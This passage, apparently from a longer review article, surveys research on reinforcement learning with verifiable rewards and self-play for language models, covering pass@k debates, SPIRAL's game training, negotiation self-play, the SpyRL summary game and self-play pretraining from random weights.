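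*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) checks the reasoning on a larger scale. It counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and sound reasoning, as judged by another model. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The trained model's scores stayed high even when its reasoning had to pass every one of several checks. However, the judge had only 8 billion parameters, and even much stronger models miss many faults in proofs.

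Programs are harder to get right by guessing, but weak tests can inflate pass@k too, as they inflated AlphaCode's scores.

### Problems the base model never solved

Some researchers think Yue and colleagues stopped training too early. In ProRL, a 2025 project, NVIDIA researchers trained a small model for much longer and reported that it could solve problems its base model never solved. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives a possible reason for the disagreement. In its 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k with many attempts fell sharply during the first pass through the training data (about 160 steps). Scores with one attempt and with many then rose slowly. Yue and colleagues saw no such recovery by step 450, so longer training does not always help.

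*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains, so an overall pass@256 score would hide them. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

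Some of the apparent gains could be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts in a first run. A second run of 256 attempts, without any training, would have a 40% chance of solving it at least once. A fair count of the gains needs to compare the trained model with a second run of the base model.

Even real gains may come from improving skills the model already had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. Making a model more reliable therefore adds ability on long problems, because it can now solve ones that were out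 of reach in practice, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

The base model's measured ability also depends on the test. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed models to interact with their surroundings before answering. On one group of tasks, a base model solved 6% within 64 attempts when it had to answer immediately, but 84% when it had one round of interaction. Reinforcement learning expanded what the agents could solve, but only on a small set of tasks.

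Frontier models have since settled open problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, but those results don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Measuring that would require comparing each model with its own base model, which usually only the laboratory can do.

### Better mathematics from tic-tac-toe

Testing a model on tasks unlike those it trained on also helps show what it has learned. Training on coding tasks improved Absolute Zero's mathematics, but writing and tracing programs already involves calculation. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on simpler games: tic-tac-toe, a small negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards.

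In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of a game, and the game's rules determine the winner. This is close to AlphaZero's training, but without search. The two sides may not have equal chances. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for example, so a win for the first player is weaker evidence of good play. To correct for this, SPIRAL keeps a running average of the results for each game and role, subtracts it from each result, and trains the model on the difference.

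Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the first player averages 0.4. Subtracting this average gives the first player a credit of 0.6 for a win. The second player averages −0.4, so it gets 1.4 for a win. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The researchers compared self-play with training on 25,000 winning games by a stronger model. The table gives the average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning:

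| Starting model | Before training | Imitating games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues think the games encouraged useful habits, such as considering each case in turn, though tic-tac-toe cannot have taught the models algebra. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player with the lowest card who faces a bet can compare folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. Late in training, this kind of analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions that another model classified. Calculating expected values transferred less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

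Much of the gain probably came from bringing out reasoning the models could already do. The last model in the table, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, gained only 1.4 points. The benchmarks measured success on single attempts, so they cannot show whether the games enabled the models to solve any problems they couldn't solve before.

The changing opponent in self-play still seems to have mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. When it trained against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. The researchers think the model had learned to exploit Gemini's weaknesses.

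### More agreements, but little better bargaining

A higher score in the game itself can be misleading too. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 by self-play in Deal or No Deal, where two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own values for the items. The players exchange messages and then submit private proposals, and both get nothing unless the proposals match.

In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores. After ten rounds, its average score in games with itself had risen from 0.4 to 5.8 when each player kept its own points, and from 0.7 to 12.1 when the players shared them. The gains carried over to games with people, where the scores rose from 0.8 to 4.9 and from 4.6 to 11.6, respectively.

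The model had mostly learned to finish the game. When players kept their own points, the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4% with training. Points per agreement, calculated by dividing the average score by this share, barely changed, going from about 5.9 to 6.0. When players shared their points, points per agreement rose from roughly 10 to 13.

The trained model made fewer invalid proposals and was much less likely to invent items or contradict itself, but it still missed better deals. When players kept their own points, only 49% of its games with people ended in a division that could not have been improved for one player without hurting the other. Fine-tuning on just 300 games between people raised the original model's score against itself to 5.3, which also suggests that most of the gain came from learning to play a valid game.

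The researchers also tried a zero-sum version, in which each player's reward was their own points minus the other's. Self-play's mathematical guarantee applies to this kind of game, but the model did not improve against GPT-4. It learned to reach agreements with copies of itself and often failed to reach them with anyone else. The guarantee describes where ideal training ends up, so we can infer little from it about ten rounds of fine-tuning.

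### Finding the writer who missed part of the text

Summaries and stories have no rules that decide which is best. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, turned writing them into a game with a known answer. Their method, SpyRL, is based on the party game Who Is the Spy?:

1. Five copies of a model receive the same document, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text hidden.
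2. All five write a summary.
3. The copies read all the summaries and vote on which one the spy wrote.
4. The system rewards correct votes. It also rewards the writers according to how few votes they received.

The system assigns the spy role, so it can check every vote without a judge. Training alternates between writing and voting, so both roles keep improving.

Let *m*ₛ be the number of votes for the spy, *m*ⱼ the number for another writer, and *m̄* the average for the four writers who saw the whole document. The rewards are

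spy: −β(*m*ₛ − *m̄*)

other writer: (β/4)(*m*ₛ − *m̄*) − λ(*m*ⱼ − *m̄*)

where β and λ set the strength of the two parts. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two. The average for the other four is 0.5, so the spy earns −2.5. The writer who drew two votes earns −0.875, and the remaining three earn 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, and a writer who saw the whole document still does badly if the summary looks incomplete.

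SpyRL then subtracts an average for each role, as SPIRAL does. Without this step, training on mathematics made the model worse than before.

Wang and colleagues asked ten doctoral students to rank stories without knowing which model had written them. On two sets of prompts, the students preferred SpyRL's stories to those of the original Qwen3-4B in 80% and 85% of comparisons, and to those of a model trained with Absolute Zero in 74% and 72%. In evaluations by GPT-4o, SpyRL did nearly as well as training with GPT-4o as the judge, which cost about $900 more.

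Only the voting in the game can be checked. The writers' rewards still depend on the opinions of other copies of the model, which may share their blind spots. Hiding text also makes the game mainly a test of whether a summary is complete and faithful to its source, so a dull but thorough summary would be hard to identify as the spy's. The votes did match GPT-4o's judgments of quality fairly well. In 100 games of each kind, summaries and stories with more votes tended to rank worse.

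The spy was important to the result. In the mathematics version, players write and solve a problem based on a text. SpyRL raised the model's score on one benchmark from 68.2% to 79.5%, but only to 71.6% when every player saw the whole text.

The skills transferred only between similar tasks. Training the model on summaries improved its stories, and training it on stories slightly improved its summaries. Training it on mathematics made both worse, and its stories then beat the original model's only 40.9% of the time.

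### Self-play from random weights

All of these experiments began with a model that had already learned from human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, instead started with two small networks with random weights, as AlphaZero did, and trained them without any human text, images or other natural data.

The proposer writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. The language can in principle express any computation, and every string of instructions runs without an error. Each program prints a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it.

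For example, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a memory cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2. Its output begins 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty would fail here, because it could make any sequence harder by adding random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that continue what the solver has recently been learning. The reward is

*r* = |**g** · *P***d**|

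where **g** is the solver's gradient on the program's output, **d** is the change in the solver's parameters over the second half of training so far, and *P* adjusts the scale of each parameter.

CompassPlay makes a similar comparison but uses human-written problems as the reference instead of the solver's own history. A program the solver has already mastered receives almost no reward, because its gradient is close to zero.

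By round 512, the proposer had found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers. Random sampling produced none in 164 million programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds.

The researchers then tested how well the solver predicted web text, computer code, images, speech, music and DNA. They measured its loss, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte using its predictions. The loss fell steadily as they spent more computation, roughly following

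*L* = *E* + *AC*^(−α)

where *C* is the amount of computation and *E* is the level the loss approaches. For web text, α was 0.123, so using ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above *E*. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. This does not mean that self-play predicts text better, because *E* should be higher for a model that never sees any.

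The solver also learned to follow patterns from examples. Given enough examples of reversed strings in its input, it could reverse new strings almost perfectly. A solver trained on random programs in the same language showed little of this ability, and its predictions of natural data improved much more slowly. Training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

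To check that the proposer was improving, the researchers trained new solvers on programs from different stages of its training. Programs from later stages contained more learnable structure, and solvers trained on them predicted natural data better. The improvement therefore did not come only from training one solver for longer.

This is strong evidence that self-play can add ability, because there was no trained base model with abilities to bring out. Human choices still shaped the experiment, since the researchers designed the language, tried several rewards before choosing one, and used web text and DNA to select training settings. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the tests measured prediction and simple pattern-following rather than the kind of mathematics that Yue and colleagues studied.

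Self-play of this kind also cannot teach facts about the world, such as the name of a country's capital, because computation alone cannot reveal them. Cowsik and colleagues see it as a possible addition to ordinary training. When they trained a model on audio after self-play, it needed 320 million tokens to reach its final level, compared with 496 million when starting from random weights. Self-play also sped up learning on text and images. Much of the advantage in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training, so the main benefit was needing less natural data.
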